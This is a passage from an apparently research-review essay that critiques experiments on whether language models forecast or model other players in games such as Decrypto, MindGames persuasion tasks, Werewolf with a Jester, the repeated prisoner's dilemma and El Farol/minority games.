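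The researchers also stopped the game to ask Alice what Eve would guess. Eve intercepted the code on about 52% of turns, but as Alice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o1 and most of the other models predicted that she would do so on nearly every turn. They predicted this even for the first turn, when Eve had no earlier hints and could only guess at random. Telling them in the prompt that Eve did not know the keywords made no difference. The models seem to have assumed that she knew what they knew. Llama 3.1-70B, an older model, avoided this mistake more often.

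The answers also conflict with the moves, because an Alice who expected Eve to work out the code from her hints should have chosen other hints. In 2026, Rocca and colleagues found a related error in the written reasoning of models that had failed their dialogue game. The models often treated what only one player knew as known to both. The frontier models that succeeded in that game are newer than any that Lupu and colleagues tested, so the Decrypto scores may well be out of date.

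### Finding out what somebody knows and wants

Decrypto players receive all their information from the rules and the record of play, but the player in MindGames, a task Moore and colleagues presented at the COLM conference in 2025, may have to seek it out. A persuader tries to make a target choose one of three policy proposals, which differ in their effects on three outcomes, including the speed of AI development and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects and the target knows five. The persuader can reveal facts but can't lie.

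The researchers set up each game so that the target starts out preferring proposal C, would prefer B if it knew everything, and will choose A, the persuader's favourite, only after learning two particular facts. Suppose the target dislikes fast development. Telling it that A will slow development down and C will speed it up makes it choose A. If the persuader adds that B will also slow development down and will increase public trust, which the target likes, the target chooses B instead. The persuader therefore fails if it reveals either everything or nothing. A persuader who reveals six facts at random succeeds about 7.5% of the time.

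The target was a computer program that always chose the best proposal according to its values and the facts it had. It answered questions truthfully but volunteered no other information. The persuader could see what the target knew and valued in the "revealed" condition, but had to ask in the "hidden" condition.

The 124 human participants succeeded in 29% of hidden games and 22% of revealed ones, which is not a significant difference. OpenAI's o1-preview succeeded in 78% of revealed games but did no better than chance in hidden ones, mainly because it didn't ask what the target knew and valued. People asked about everything the target knew and valued in about 40% of games, while no model did so in more than 23%.

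One variant gives the planning objection some support. When the researchers made the model choose on every turn between asking a question and revealing a fact, o1-preview succeeded in 80% of 20 hidden games. It could evidently use the answers once each turn presented asking as an option. Someone who saw only the original hidden score might have concluded that it couldn't reason about the target at all.

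*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gap remained in a newer model, OpenAI's o3, which succeeded in 65% of revealed games and 6% of hidden ones. The researchers interpret this as a sign that o3 associates mental states with behaviour without understanding how one causes the other. They acknowledge that limited planning or memory, or an unusually unhelpful target, could produce the same scores.

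They then replaced the program with people, who were told to act on assigned values. o3 succeeded in 51% of hidden games, against 34% for human persuaders, and neither did significantly better when shown the target's knowledge and values. Only 43 of o3's hidden games remained after exclusions, but a rise from 6% to 51% is unlikely to be due to chance. Rhetoric can sway people, and they may mention what they want without being asked, so success at persuading them is poor evidence of belief attribution, even if the persuader is better at it than most humans.

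A high score in the hidden condition against the program would be much better evidence. The persuader would have to use both what the target wants and what it knows, so the score would support both goal attribution and belief attribution. The remaining alternative explanation is that the persuader learned a routine of asking for two lists and then solving a puzzle. Such a routine would meet the definition of other-modelling, because it would use the target's knowledge and values to choose what to say, but it would work equally well on a machine with adjustable settings. One of the variants did describe the target as an automated system and avoided words like "think" and "believe".

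The revealed condition is weaker evidence because the prompt contains both lists. A model that does well there can predict how a fact affects stated preferences. It hasn't shown that it would look for those preferences, or notice that they matter, if the prompt didn't supply them.

### When opponents break the rules

A separate project with almost the same name let language-model agents play against one another. *MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on a competition at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, for which 76 teams submitted 944 agents. They played four games:

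- Colonel Blotto, in which two players secretly divide troops among three battlefields, and whoever wins more battlefields wins the round.
- A three-player prisoner's dilemma with a chance to talk before each decision.
- Codenames, in which one member of a team gives a one-word clue and the other works out which words on the board it refers to.
- Secret Mafia, in which a few hidden mafia members try to eliminate the other players before those players identify them and vote them out.

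A high rank in Colonel Blotto may reflect action forecasting, because an opponent who keeps sending most of its troops to the same place is easy to exploit, but a well-trained habit may do just as well. One team trained a network of only 6.8 million parameters, tiny by the standards of language models, and it won 78.4% of its Blotto games. A version of Qwen3-8B trained by trial and error ranked highest over the first three games, ahead of agents running on the far larger GPT-5. The ranking doesn't show whether the training taught it to read opponents or just to play moves that most opponents handle badly.

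The organisers also found that high ranks could result from other players' errors rather than the winner's reasoning. In the final stage, 38.6% of Codenames games ended because somebody gave an illegal clue, and 50.3% of Secret Mafia games contained at least one error, such as an attempt to protect a player who was already out. An agent could therefore rise in the Mafia ranking just by following the rules. The prisoner's dilemma had no such errors, but its scores don't show whether a player forecast anything, because it can cooperate or defect without doing so.

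### A player who wants to look guilty

Avalon, the game behind the 2026 benchmark Avalon-ToM-Bench, is a hidden-role game like Secret Mafia. *AVCORP* (2026) describes its basic form, in which an Evil minority knows everybody's side and each member of the Good majority knows only their own. The fuller version includes Merlin, a Good player who knows who is Evil. If the Evil team is losing, one of its members, the Assassin, can still win by naming Merlin at the end. To identify Merlin by reasoning, the Assassin has to work out whose words and votes suggest that they know who is Evil, so a high success rate could be evidence that a model attributes beliefs to other players.

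It could also come from a verbal cue. If Merlin tends to sound more certain than the others, an Assassin can pick the most confident speaker without considering what anyone knows. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) reports that training on wins and losses improved play in the Assassin's role more clearly than in the three other roles tested. The Assassin's messages became much shorter as its results improved. This would fit a player that had found a cue, but one that had learned to reason more efficiently might also write less.

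*Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) describes a game in which following the most obvious cue can lead to the wrong action. In ordinary Werewolf, two hidden Werewolves kill a player each night, and during the day everybody debates and votes on whom to vote out. The Villagers can do well by voting out whoever seems most suspicious. A player who has thought about what the Werewolves want would usually vote the same way, so the vote doesn't show whether a player has reasoned about the Werewolves' goals. Mittal added a Jester, who wins only by being voted out, in which case both of the other sides lose. The Jester therefore tries to look suspicious, and the right response to a suspicious player depends on whether that player wants to be voted out.

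The experiment ran 60 ten-player games with GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, with one model playing all the roles in each game. The Jester won 55% of the games, the Villagers 37% and the Werewolves 8%. In a control with GPT-4.1, Mittal replaced the Jester with another Villager, and the Villagers won all 11 games, compared with 35% when the Jester was present. Some of that drop would happen with any players, because the Jester gives the Villagers an extra way to lose.

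The Werewolves' votes are more revealing. A Werewolf who helps to expel the Jester loses immediately, yet GPT-4.1's Werewolves voted for the Jester on the first day in 60–70% of games. Llama's did so in 30–40% of games and DeepSeek's in 20–30%. GPT-4.1 made the mistake just as often when Mittal shuffled the roles between games, so it wasn't reacting to a particular player's name.

Mittal also had DeepSeek-V3.1 read the public record of finished games and guess each player's role. It identified the Jester 25% of the time, which is chance level for four roles, and Mittal concludes that the Werewolves had no way to recognise the Jester. This seems too generous to the Werewolves, who know each other and so only need to tell the Jester from the Villagers. Other players rated the Jester as far more suspicious than the Villagers, so suspicious behaviour by anyone other than a Werewolf's partner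 would have been a good clue.

If a model playing the Werewolves reliably avoided voting to expel the Jester, that would be some evidence that it attributes goals to other players. But the prompts already warned players not to expel somebody merely for looking suspicious, because that person might be the Jester, so the model could simply be following instructions. A stricter test would remove the warning and, as with the hider's bonus, change only the other player's payoff, so that the Jester wins by being expelled in some games and by surviving in others. A model that attributes goals should change its vote as soon as it reads the new rule.

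## Cooperation without a model of the partner

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard game for studying cooperation between players who could gain by cheating each other. Each of two players chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will choose. These are the usual payoffs:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | player 3, partner 3 | player 0, partner 5 |
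| Player defects | player 5, partner 0 | player 1, partner 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, including the version that Riemer and colleagues used, defecting earns more whatever the partner does, so in a single round a player who only wants points can defect without thinking about the partner. But two defectors earn 1 point each, when they could have earned 3 each if both had cooperated. If the same players meet repeatedly, defecting may lose the player points later, because the partner may retaliate.

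Research on the repeated game often refers to four simple strategies, none of which involves predicting the partner's moves. Always cooperate and always defect ignore what the partner does. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Win-stay-lose-shift, the simplest reward learner from hide-and-seek, also cooperates in the first round, then repeats its move after a win (5 or 3 points) and switches after a loss (1 or 0 points).

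Suppose a tested model cooperates in every round with a partner that plays tit-for-tat. The model may be playing tit-for-tat too, with no defections to copy, or it may be predicting that the partner would answer a defection with a defection. A model that makes this prediction does best to cooperate as long as the match is likely to continue for a while. Defecting once and then returning to cooperation would earn it 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3, and defecting for good would earn it 5 once and then 1 in every later round. Always cooperate and win-stay-lose-shift would also produce unbroken cooperation here, so more rounds of it don't help distinguish these possibilities.

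### Partners that separate copying from forecasting

Tests with other partners can tell them apart. The table assumes that the forecaster knows what kind of partner it has, either because it has tried defecting or because the experimenter has described the partner.

| Partner | Copier | Forecaster that only wants points | Forecaster that also values the partner's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays tit-for-tat | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
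| Always cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| Chooses at random | Repeats the partner's last move | Defects | Cooperates |
| Punishes only after two defections in a row | Cooperates | Defects every other round | Cooperates |

With a partner that always cooperates, a forecaster that maximises its own points defects and earns 5 per round, while the copier keeps cooperating and earns 3. A kind player may also cooperate. If it values each of the partner's points at more than two thirds of one of its own, mutual cooperation is worth more than 3 + 2 = 5 to it, which is the payoff for defecting, so it will cooperate even if it predicts that the partner would never retaliate. A model that keeps cooperating may therefore be a copier with no forecast or a kind player with an accurate one. Defecting isn't conclusive either, because win-stay-lose-shift, which makes no forecast, would keep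 defecting against this partner after a single accidental defection.

The problem with kindness doesn't arise when the partner chooses each move by tossing a coin. Nothing the player does can affect the next toss, so a forecaster has no reason to change its choice from round to round. It always defects if it only wants points, averaging 3 instead of 1.5, or always cooperates if it is kind enough. A copier repeats the partner's previous move, so its choices follow the coin one round late. But a model that ignores the coin may have a fixed habit rather than a forecast, so a test with this partner can only rule out copying.

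Against a partner that punishes only after two defections in a row, the most profitable plan is to defect every other round, which averages 4 points per round. None of the four named strategies does this. If a model alternated with this partner but cooperated steadily with a tit-for-tat partner, its behaviour would be hard to explain unless it was predicting how each partner would respond. A reward learner that kept separate scores for different recent histories might eventually learn the same pattern, so the early rounds would be the most informative.

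### GPT-4 and the partner that took turns

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4, two earlier OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B, all of which are now old, against some partners of this kind. Each game lasted ten rounds. The prisoner's dilemma had the same payoffs as Riemer and colleagues' version, with 8 points for mutual cooperation and 10 for defecting against a cooperator.

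GPT-4 cooperated in every round with a partner that always cooperated and earned 80 points, although it could have earned 100 by defecting. When another partner defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, GPT-4 defected in all nine. A strategy called grim trigger, which cooperates until the partner first defects and then defects in every later round, would have made the same moves in both games without predicting anything.

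But grim trigger can't explain why GPT-4 defected from the first round when the researchers told it beforehand that the partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate. Always defecting is the best response to that partner. GPT-4 may have used the description to forecast the partner's moves, or it may have been retaliating against the defection mentioned in the description. Telling GPT-4 that the partner never defects would help to separate these explanations.

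The researchers also used the battle of the sexes, again with payoffs of 10 and 7, and nothing for either player if their choices differ. People often solve this game by taking turns. Against a partner that alternated between the two options, GPT-4 kept choosing its favourite and coordinated only half the time, which earns 50 points over ten rounds instead of the 85 from following the alternation. Changing the wording, the labels or the payoffs didn't make it alternate.

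GPT-4 could nevertheless predict the pattern. When the researchers asked it for the partner's next move, it answered correctly from round 5 onwards, or from round 3 when they described the game as being between two other players. When they had it predict the partner's move before choosing its own, it began alternating from round 5. Later experiments on repeated play have also used this technique.

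This is fairly good evidence of action forecasting in the prompted version, because it began alternating as soon as its predictions became accurate. It also suggests that GPT-4 wasn't forecasting when it played normally, or at least wasn't using the forecast to choose. The prompt may therefore have created the behaviour that the test was supposed to detect. In a further experiment with 195 people, the version that predicted first coordinated with them more often in the battle of the sexes, and the people scored higher. Their scores in the prisoner's dilemma did not differ significantly between the two versions.

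### Sorting play into named strategies

Researchers can also look for the strategy that best fits a record of play. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on simulated games played by the four named strategies, with occasional random errors, and used it to label ten-round games between language models. Win-stay-lose-shift was the most common label for Llama 3.1 405B (46.5%) and GPT-4o (34.1%). The most common label for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was always cooperate (31.7%).

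The labels shifted with the language of the prompt, although the paper is inconsistent about how. According to the main text, Arabic prompts led to the most unconditional defection, followed by Vietnamese prompts, whereas the appendix lists English prompts as leading to the most unconditional defection and Vietnamese prompts to the most unconditional cooperation. A larger follow-up, *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026), covered 1,800 games in five languages with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. The always-defect strategy accounted for 30% of classified play in Arabic and 22% in English, while win-stay-lose-shift accounted for 18% in Arabic and 29% in French.

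A rule that used only the payoffs and the record of play would give the same answer in every language, so something else must have influenced these models. They may have been following habits picked up from text in each language, but the experiment doesn't rule out that they were predicting their partner's moves and expected speakers of different languages to behave differently.

The effect of the stakes is harder to explain if GPT-4o simply forecasts its partner's moves and maximises its own points. Multiplying every payoff by the same number doesn't change the best response to a given forecast, yet the always-defect share of GPT-4o's play fell from about 49% to about 21% when the stakes were a hundred times larger. To explain the drop, GPT-4o would have to expect its partner to react to the size of the payoffs.

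The labels are also uncertain. About a quarter of the sequences that Huynh and colleagues (2026) classified with high confidence fitted more than one strategy. Their classifier was 98.4% accurate on simulated games, but the opponent in those games moved at random, which quickly reveals differences between strategies that don't show when two language models settle into cooperation. The researchers had also assigned each model a cooperative or selfish personality, so a model that always cooperated may just have been following instructions.

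In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) asked each model what it would do after every possible outcome of the previous round, 50 times per outcome. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B all cooperated every time after mutual cooperation. After mutual defection, Claude Sonnet 4 always cooperated, GPT-4o never did, and Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated 21 times out of 50. A match in which both sides kept cooperating would not have shown these differences.

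Together with the opening move, the answers give five probabilities for each model, forming a small response table like those discussed earlier. These probabilities can predict how the model would do against new opponents, provided that its moves depend only on the previous round. But they don't show whether GPT-4o defects after mutual defection because it expects another defection or because defecting is its fixed response to that outcome.

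### Familiar games with altered payoffs

Changing a game may reveal whether a model is repeating a published solution. Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.7 and 4, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, they kept the payoffs but renamed the actions "stag" and "hare", after a different game, the stag hunt. The stronger models played much as before, while Mistral Large became less consistent.

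In another version they kept the names "cooperate" and "defect" but used the stag hunt's payoffs:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates, original game | 4 | 1 |
| Player defects, original game | 6 | 2 |
| Player cooperates, altered game | 6 | 1 |
| Player defects, altered game | 4 | 2 |

In the altered game, the best choice in a single round depends on what the partner will do. If q is the chance that the partner cooperates, cooperating earns 1 + 5q on average and defecting earns 2 + 2q, so cooperating is better when q is above one third. Many of the models moved towards cooperation, though Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 remained cautious.

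The models' switch shows that they weren't just reciting an answer to the prisoner's dilemma, but it doesn't show that they forecast anything. The largest payoff is 6 in both games, for defecting in the original and for cooperating in the altered one, so a player that always chose the largest payoff would switch too. An experimenter could test for forecasting by keeping the altered payoffs and showing the model records of partners that had cooperated either one time in five or one time in two. Only a player that used the records should choose differently depending on the partner.

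Georgousis and colleagues also tripled the points at stake when paper meets rock in rock-paper-scissors. Many models kept playing the three moves about equally often. The new equilibrium is to play scissors three times in five and the other moves once in five each, because the higher stake makes paper more attractive to both players and scissors beats paper. The researchers treat a shift towards the moves with higher rewards as a sign of adaptation, which would seem to favour paper. However, a shift to paper would show only that a model had responded to the larger reward, while a shift to scissors might show that it had considered how the reward affects its opponent.

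The study's "opponent comprehension" measure has a misleading name. It is the earliest round after which a model earns at least as much as its opponent in 90% of the remaining rounds. A player that always defects in the prisoner's dilemma never earns less than its opponent in any round, so it meets this standard from the start, whether or not it understands its opponent. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 often met it from round 1 against an opponent that always defected, before they had seen any moves. They were probably defecting by default, since they also tended to defect against copies of themselves.

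### When the models explain their moves

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) make the much stronger claim that language models reason about both their opponents and the time remaining, and that this reasoning determines their moves. They ran seven tournaments in which models from OpenAI, Google and, in the last tournament, Anthropic played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another and against programs such as tit-for-tat. More successful players received more copies in the next phase. The models produced nearly 32,000 moves and wrote a short rationale before each one.

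Two other language models, versions of Gemini and Claude, then labelled a 10% sample of the rationales according to whether they contained "opponent modelling". The two models gave the same label to 86.6% of the sample, and about three quarters of those rationales were labelled as containing it. But Gemini applied the label only to rationales with an explicit hypothesis about the opponent's strategy, such as that it seemed to be playing tit-for-tat, while Claude applied it to any reasoning that depended on the opponent's past moves.

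Claude's standard counts "they defected, so I will defect" as modelling an opponent, although this is only tit-for-tat put into words. Gemini's standard is closer to what a test of other-modelling needs, but even an explicit hypothesis about the opponent may have no effect on the move. One rationale from Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly identified that the opponent was alternating and predicted a defection, but it then stated that defecting would give a higher payoff whether or not the prediction was right, so the model would have made the same move without the prediction.

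Payne and Alloui-Cros reply that the rationales vary too systematically with the moves to play no part in choosing them. When an opponent had just defected, OpenAI's models retaliated 76.2% of the time if they wrote about the opponent and never if they didn't. But there were only about 23 cases in which they didn't, and a model already inclined to retaliate might be more likely to mention the opponent.

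One of Gemini's mistakes provides better evidence. In a game with a 75% chance of ending after each round, Gemini calculated that the match would last four rounds on average, instead of 1.33. It cooperated, citing the value of a long relationship, although it defected in nearly every other decision in that tournament. The wrong number would explain the unusual move, which suggests that the calculation affected the choice. But the calculation was about the length of the match, and one example can't show how often the models used what they wrote about opponents. Editing the rationales before the models chose would test this more directly.

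### Cooperating until the last round

The strongest behavioural evidence that a player models its partner comes from changing how long a match will last. This doesn't affect what any single round pays. It matters to a player that only wants points because it affects how much the partner can still do in return. Match length might therefore influence such a player's choices only through its forecast of the partner's behaviour (an exclusion restriction).

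Payne and Alloui-Cros told the models the chance that the match would end after each round. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 85% of the time when this chance was 10%, 77% when it was 25% and 2% when it was 75%. At 75%, defecting throughout against a tit-for-tat partner earns about 5.3 points on average, while cooperating earns 4. GPT-4o mini cooperated more when the match was likely to end sooner, 88% of the time at 10% and 96% at 75%, so its cooperation evidently didn't depend on the threat of retaliation.

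A known last round removes that threat. Pal and colleagues had their five models play games of exactly ten rounds, and only GPT-5 defected in the last round, after cooperating in the first nine. This is the best response to tit-for-tat, since defecting in round nine would earn 5 + 1 = 6 points over the last two rounds, while waiting until round ten earns 3 + 5 = 8. Some newer models behave similarly. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models in ten-round cooperation games. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than 54% of cases up to round nine and never in round ten, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round.

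Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that it may not be inclined to reason backwards from the end of the game. Claude could also be copying its partner's previous move. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 92.8% of rounds after its partner had cooperated and in only 4.5% after a defection. This is close to tit-for-tat, and a tit-for-tat player has no reason to treat the last round differently.

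Defecting in the last round doesn't require a forecast, because it scores higher whatever the partner does. The evidence is the combination of cooperating earlier and defecting at the end. Unconditional kindness, tit-for-tat and a fixed habit of cooperating would all have produced more cooperation at the end, so GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were probably doing something else. A plausible explanation is that they expected retaliation, but this would only be action forecasting, since a player can expect a defection to follow a defection without any idea of what the partner wants or believes.

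A model could also have learned from textbooks that players should cooperate in long games and defect at the end. To test this, an experimenter could tell the model that its partner will cooperate whatever happens. A model that predicts its partner's moves and maximises only its own points should then defect from the first round, while a model following the textbook rule would still defect only in the last.

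Changing the payoffs would be a similar test for games that end at random. With the usual payoffs, cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner stops being the best plan once the chance of ending after each round exceeds one third. If defecting against a cooperator earned 4 points instead of 5, the threshold would be two thirds. At a 50% chance of ending, a forecaster should start by defecting when defection earns 5 points and by cooperating when it earns 4. A model that had only learned to defect in short games would do the same in both cases.

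## Group coordination in El Farol and minority games

El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico, used to have Irish music on Thursday nights, and the evening was pleasant only if the bar wasn't too crowded. Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, turned this into a forecasting problem. Each week, 100 people decide whether to go to a bar with 60 seats. They can't talk to one another first, and they know only how many people came in past weeks. Anyone who expects fewer than 60 people should go, and anyone who expects more should stay at home.

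At El Farol, a forecast that everyone shares is always wrong, whereas two players in a prisoner's dilemma can both predict each other correctly. If all 100 people expect a quiet night, they all go and the bar is packed, and if they all expect a crowd, nobody goes. A forecast that most people share also fails. In Arthur's example, 70% of people's forecasting rules predict more than 60 customers for some time, so only about 30 people turn up. People then switch from those rules to ones that predicted about 30, which restores the balance between high and low forecasts.

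Arthur simulated customers who each held several simple rules for predicting attendance, such as assuming it would match last week's, and followed whichever rule had worked best so far. Attendance fluctuated around 60. Zambrano later showed that it resembled attendance in a Nash equilibrium in which everybody randomises, although the customers' rules did not refer to equilibrium and the simulation was deterministic.

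Challet, Marsili and Ottino point out in *Shedding light on El Farol* that customers with no intelligence at all can produce an average near 60, so such an average isn't evidence of sensible forecasting. If each customer picks a forecast at random from the 101 whole numbers from 0 to 100, 60 of those numbers are below 60. Each customer therefore goes with probability 60/101, and attendance averages 59.4. It falls between 55 and 64 on about two nights in three. Making the fluctuations smaller than that is the difficult part.

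A customer's actions also reveal little about the forecast behind them, because a customer who expects 5 people and one who expects 59 both go. If customers remember only last week's attendance, there are 101¹⁰¹ possible forecasting rules but only 2¹⁰¹ ways of turning that attendance into a decision. Each pattern of behaviour therefore fits an enormous number of forecasting rules, and it also fits a table that maps attendance directly to a decision without any forecast.

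### The minority game

Challet and Zhang, in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* (1997), simplified El Farol by giving the players nothing but response tables. Their minority game works as follows:

1. An odd number of players, N, choose side A or side B at the same time. Everyone on the side with fewer players wins a point.
2. All the players see which side won in each of the last m rounds, but not by how much. There are 2ᵐ possible records of this kind.
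3. Before the game, each player draws a few response tables at random and keeps them throughout. A table lists one move for every possible record, so with m = 3 it has 8 rows, and there are 2⁸ = 256 different tables.
4. After each round, a player gives a virtual point to every one of its tables that would have chosen the winning side, whether or not it used that table.
5. In the next round, the player follows the table with the most virtual points. It tosses a coin if there is a tie.

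Here are two tables that a player might hold when m = 2:

| Last two winning sides | First table | Second table |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | B | A |
| A, then B | A | A |
| B, then A | B | A |
| B, then B | A | B |

Suppose the first table has 6 virtual points and the second has 5, and the last two winners were B and then A. The player follows the first table and chooses B. If three of the five players choose B, A wins and the second table earns a point. The tables are now tied at 6 and recommend different sides after two wins for A, so the player tosses a coin.

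The second table should not really have gained a point, because if the player had followed it, three players would have been on side A and B would have won. The player ignores its own effect on the result and, like the scorekeeper in hide-and-seek, does not represent the other players.

These players can nevertheless coordinate well. Researchers measure coordination by how far the number of players on side A is from N/2, since more players win when the sides are nearly equal. If everyone chose by coin toss, the variance of that number would be N/4, which for 101 players means a typical deviation of about 5. Robert Savit, Radu Manuca and Rick Riolo found in 1999 that the size of the fluctuations, relative to N, depends on memory m and group size N only through the ratio 2ᵐ/N (reviewed in Yeung and Zhang, *Minority Games*, 2008).

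If each player has two tables, the critical value of this ratio is about 0.34. With 101 players, that falls between the ratios for a memory of five rounds (32/101 = 0.32) and six rounds (64/101 = 0.63). Fluctuations are smallest near the critical value, where they are well below the level for players who choose by coin toss. They are far above that level at much lower ratios and approach it at very high ones.

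The similarity of the players' tables explains this. When memory is short, there are few substantially different tables, so many players follow similar ones and choose the same side. When memory is very long, the tables have so little in common that the players act as if they were choosing at random. At intermediate lengths, as Moro explains in *The Minority Game*, players tend to form two groups with nearly opposite tables, and their moves cancel out. Players can therefore coordinate well without modelling one another.

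### Replacing the past with random numbers

In *Irrelevance of memory in the minority game* (1999), Cavagna found that the players don't need to know what happened in earlier rounds. In each round of his simulations, he showed all the players the same random record instead of the real one. The players still awarded virtual points according to which side really won. With 101 players, the fluctuations were the same as with the real record at every memory length he tried. But when he gave each player a different random record, they did no better than if they had chosen at random. The players evidently needed a common signal, but it didn't have to be true. Cavagna concluded that there was "no room in this model for any kind of forecasting" based on understanding the past.

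Challet and Marsili, in *Relevance of memory in Minority Games* (2000), showed that Cavagna's result, that the real record doesn't matter, holds only below the critical ratio. Above it, some real records occur more often than others, and the fluctuations are smaller than with invented records that all occur equally often. Ho, Man and colleagues, in *Memory Is Relevant In The Symmetric Phase Of The Minority Game*, later simulated up to about 3,000 players and found that the real record also matters below the critical ratio.

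These corrections don't show that the players were forecasting one another, because they follow the same response tables in the original game and in the version with invented records. Challet and Marsili add that random records would give the same results above the critical ratio too, if each came up as often as in the original game. The sequence of results is more informative than the size of the fluctuations. Moro notes that when memory is short, attendance follows a repeating pattern in the original game but not in the version with invented records, even where the fluctuations are equally large.

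### The market-entry experiments

People also coordinate surprisingly well in market-entry games, where each player decides whether to enter a market that is profitable only if few others do. *The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 1998 experiment by Amnon Rapoport and others in which the number of entrants settled near the market's capacity, although individual players remained hard to predict. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had earlier said that such results looked "like magic", since nobody had arranged who should enter.

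Ido Erev and Rapoport reproduced the effect in 1998 with a model of reward learning. Entry pays badly when too many players enter, which makes some of them less inclined to try it again, and pays well when too few do, which encourages those who entered. People in the experiments may still have been thinking about one another, but the number of entrants doesn't show that they were.

A group can also score well while coordinating poorly over time. Papadopoulos and colleagues trained simple reward learners to compete for a prize that gave its full reward only if a single learner took it. The learners often shared the rewards very evenly in the long run, with fairness scores above 0.9, but they took turns less regularly than players who moved at random.

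### Twenty agents around a virtual bar

Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, placed 20 agents on a grid with a bar in the middle. All ran on a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. At each of 1,000 steps, an agent could move or stay, send a short message to others nearby and write itself a note for the next step. The prompt described the bar but gave the agents no goal. The bar was comfortable with fewer than 12 agents inside, and agents inside learned at each step whether it was comfortable.

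Most agents went to the bar anyway, and in all ten runs attendance rose to the threshold and settled slightly above it. When the bar became crowded, the share of agents inside who chose to stay fell from 76.5% to 42.4%, while the share of agents outside who chose to stay there rose from 39.0% to 81.2%. Takata and colleagues describe these as rational strategies that depend on the situation.

The agents inside could have been following a simple rule of leaving more readily when they read in the prompt that the bar was uncomfortable. The figures for those outside are harder to interpret, because their prompt contained no information about crowding. They couldn't receive messages from inside, so they could learn about it only from agents who had left. Crowding also came later in each run, when the agents most eager to enter had presumably done so, and those still outside may have been the ones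 inclined to wait. A steady flow of arrivals who didn't know about the crowding could also explain why attendance settled above the threshold.

In the bar version, agents usually gathered in groups before the place filled up, but when the researchers called it a library and changed nothing else, agents mostly went in separately. A player that used only the information about crowding would have behaved the same way in both versions. The agents had probably learned from their training text that people go to bars together. They don't seem to have been recalling Arthur's problem specifically, since calling the place just "Bar" made little difference.

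One agent appeared to consider the others. It left when the bar was crowded and wrote that it was moving "to create more space". But the experiment did not test whether that thought caused the move.

### Three or four agents and a shared resource

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) removed the grid and the conversation. In each round, N agents separately decide whether to request one unit of a resource that can supply C units. If more than C agents request one, the system is overloaded. An agent gains a point for requesting a unit when there is no overload or for holding back when there is one, and otherwise loses a point. The agents knew N and C, and they saw the number of requests in the last five to ten rounds. The study had 43 runs, each with three or four agents and 30 to 100 rounds.

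Mori and Johnson compared the language models with agents that request a unit at random with probability C/N, so that average demand equals capacity. With N = 3 and C = 1, that probability is 1/3:

P(no requests) = (2/3)³ = 8/27

P(exactly one request) = 3 × (1/3) × (2/3)² = 12/27

P(overload) = 1 − 8/27 − 12/27 = 7/27, or 25.9%

With four agents (N = 4) and capacity for two requests (C = 2), the right comparison is a group in which each agent makes a request with probability 1/2. Of the 16 equally likely combinations of choices, four have three requests and one has four, so the overload rate is 5/16, or 31.25%.

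In the game with N = 4 and C = 2, the smaller models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku) overloaded the system in 53.8% of rounds. The larger ones (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5) did so in 72.5%. The paper's main finding is that smarter agents did worse, but its own caveats make this doubtful. The runs also differed in the personalities that the prompts gave the agents and in how the researchers added randomness to the agents' choices, and the paper reports no significance test for the comparison.

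Personality alone had a large effect on the overload rate. When three agents on larger models competed for one unit, the rate was 25.0% if all of them were assigned a cautious personality, 70.0% if they were contrarians, 81.0% if they were trend followers and 89.0% if they were optimists. A slightly different mix of personalities could easily produce the 18.7-point gap between the smaller and larger models.

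The 72.5% overload rate is also hard to reconcile with another of the paper's results. When four agents share two units, an overload requires at least three requests, so at that rate the average agent must have requested a unit during an overload in at least 54% of all rounds. But 19 of the 20 agents in the four-agent experiments with larger models belong to a group of 42 whose average is 20.6%. If both figures describe the same runs, those 19 agents would have contributed more to overloads than the whole group of 42 did, which is impossible.

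### What the payoffs encourage

Coin-tossing is a sensible standard for protecting a power grid, but the agents were told to score as many points as possible. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that these aims differ, and they calculate that three agents sharing one unit would have the most winners per round if each requested it half the time.

With four agents and two units, the rules favour requesting even more strongly. An agent that requests a unit wins if at most one of the other three does so, while an agent that holds back wins only if all three others request one. If the other three decide by coin toss, requesting wins half the time and holding back wins one time in eight, so the best response is to request in every round.

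If everyone requests with the same probability p, the two choices are equally good when:

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² = p³

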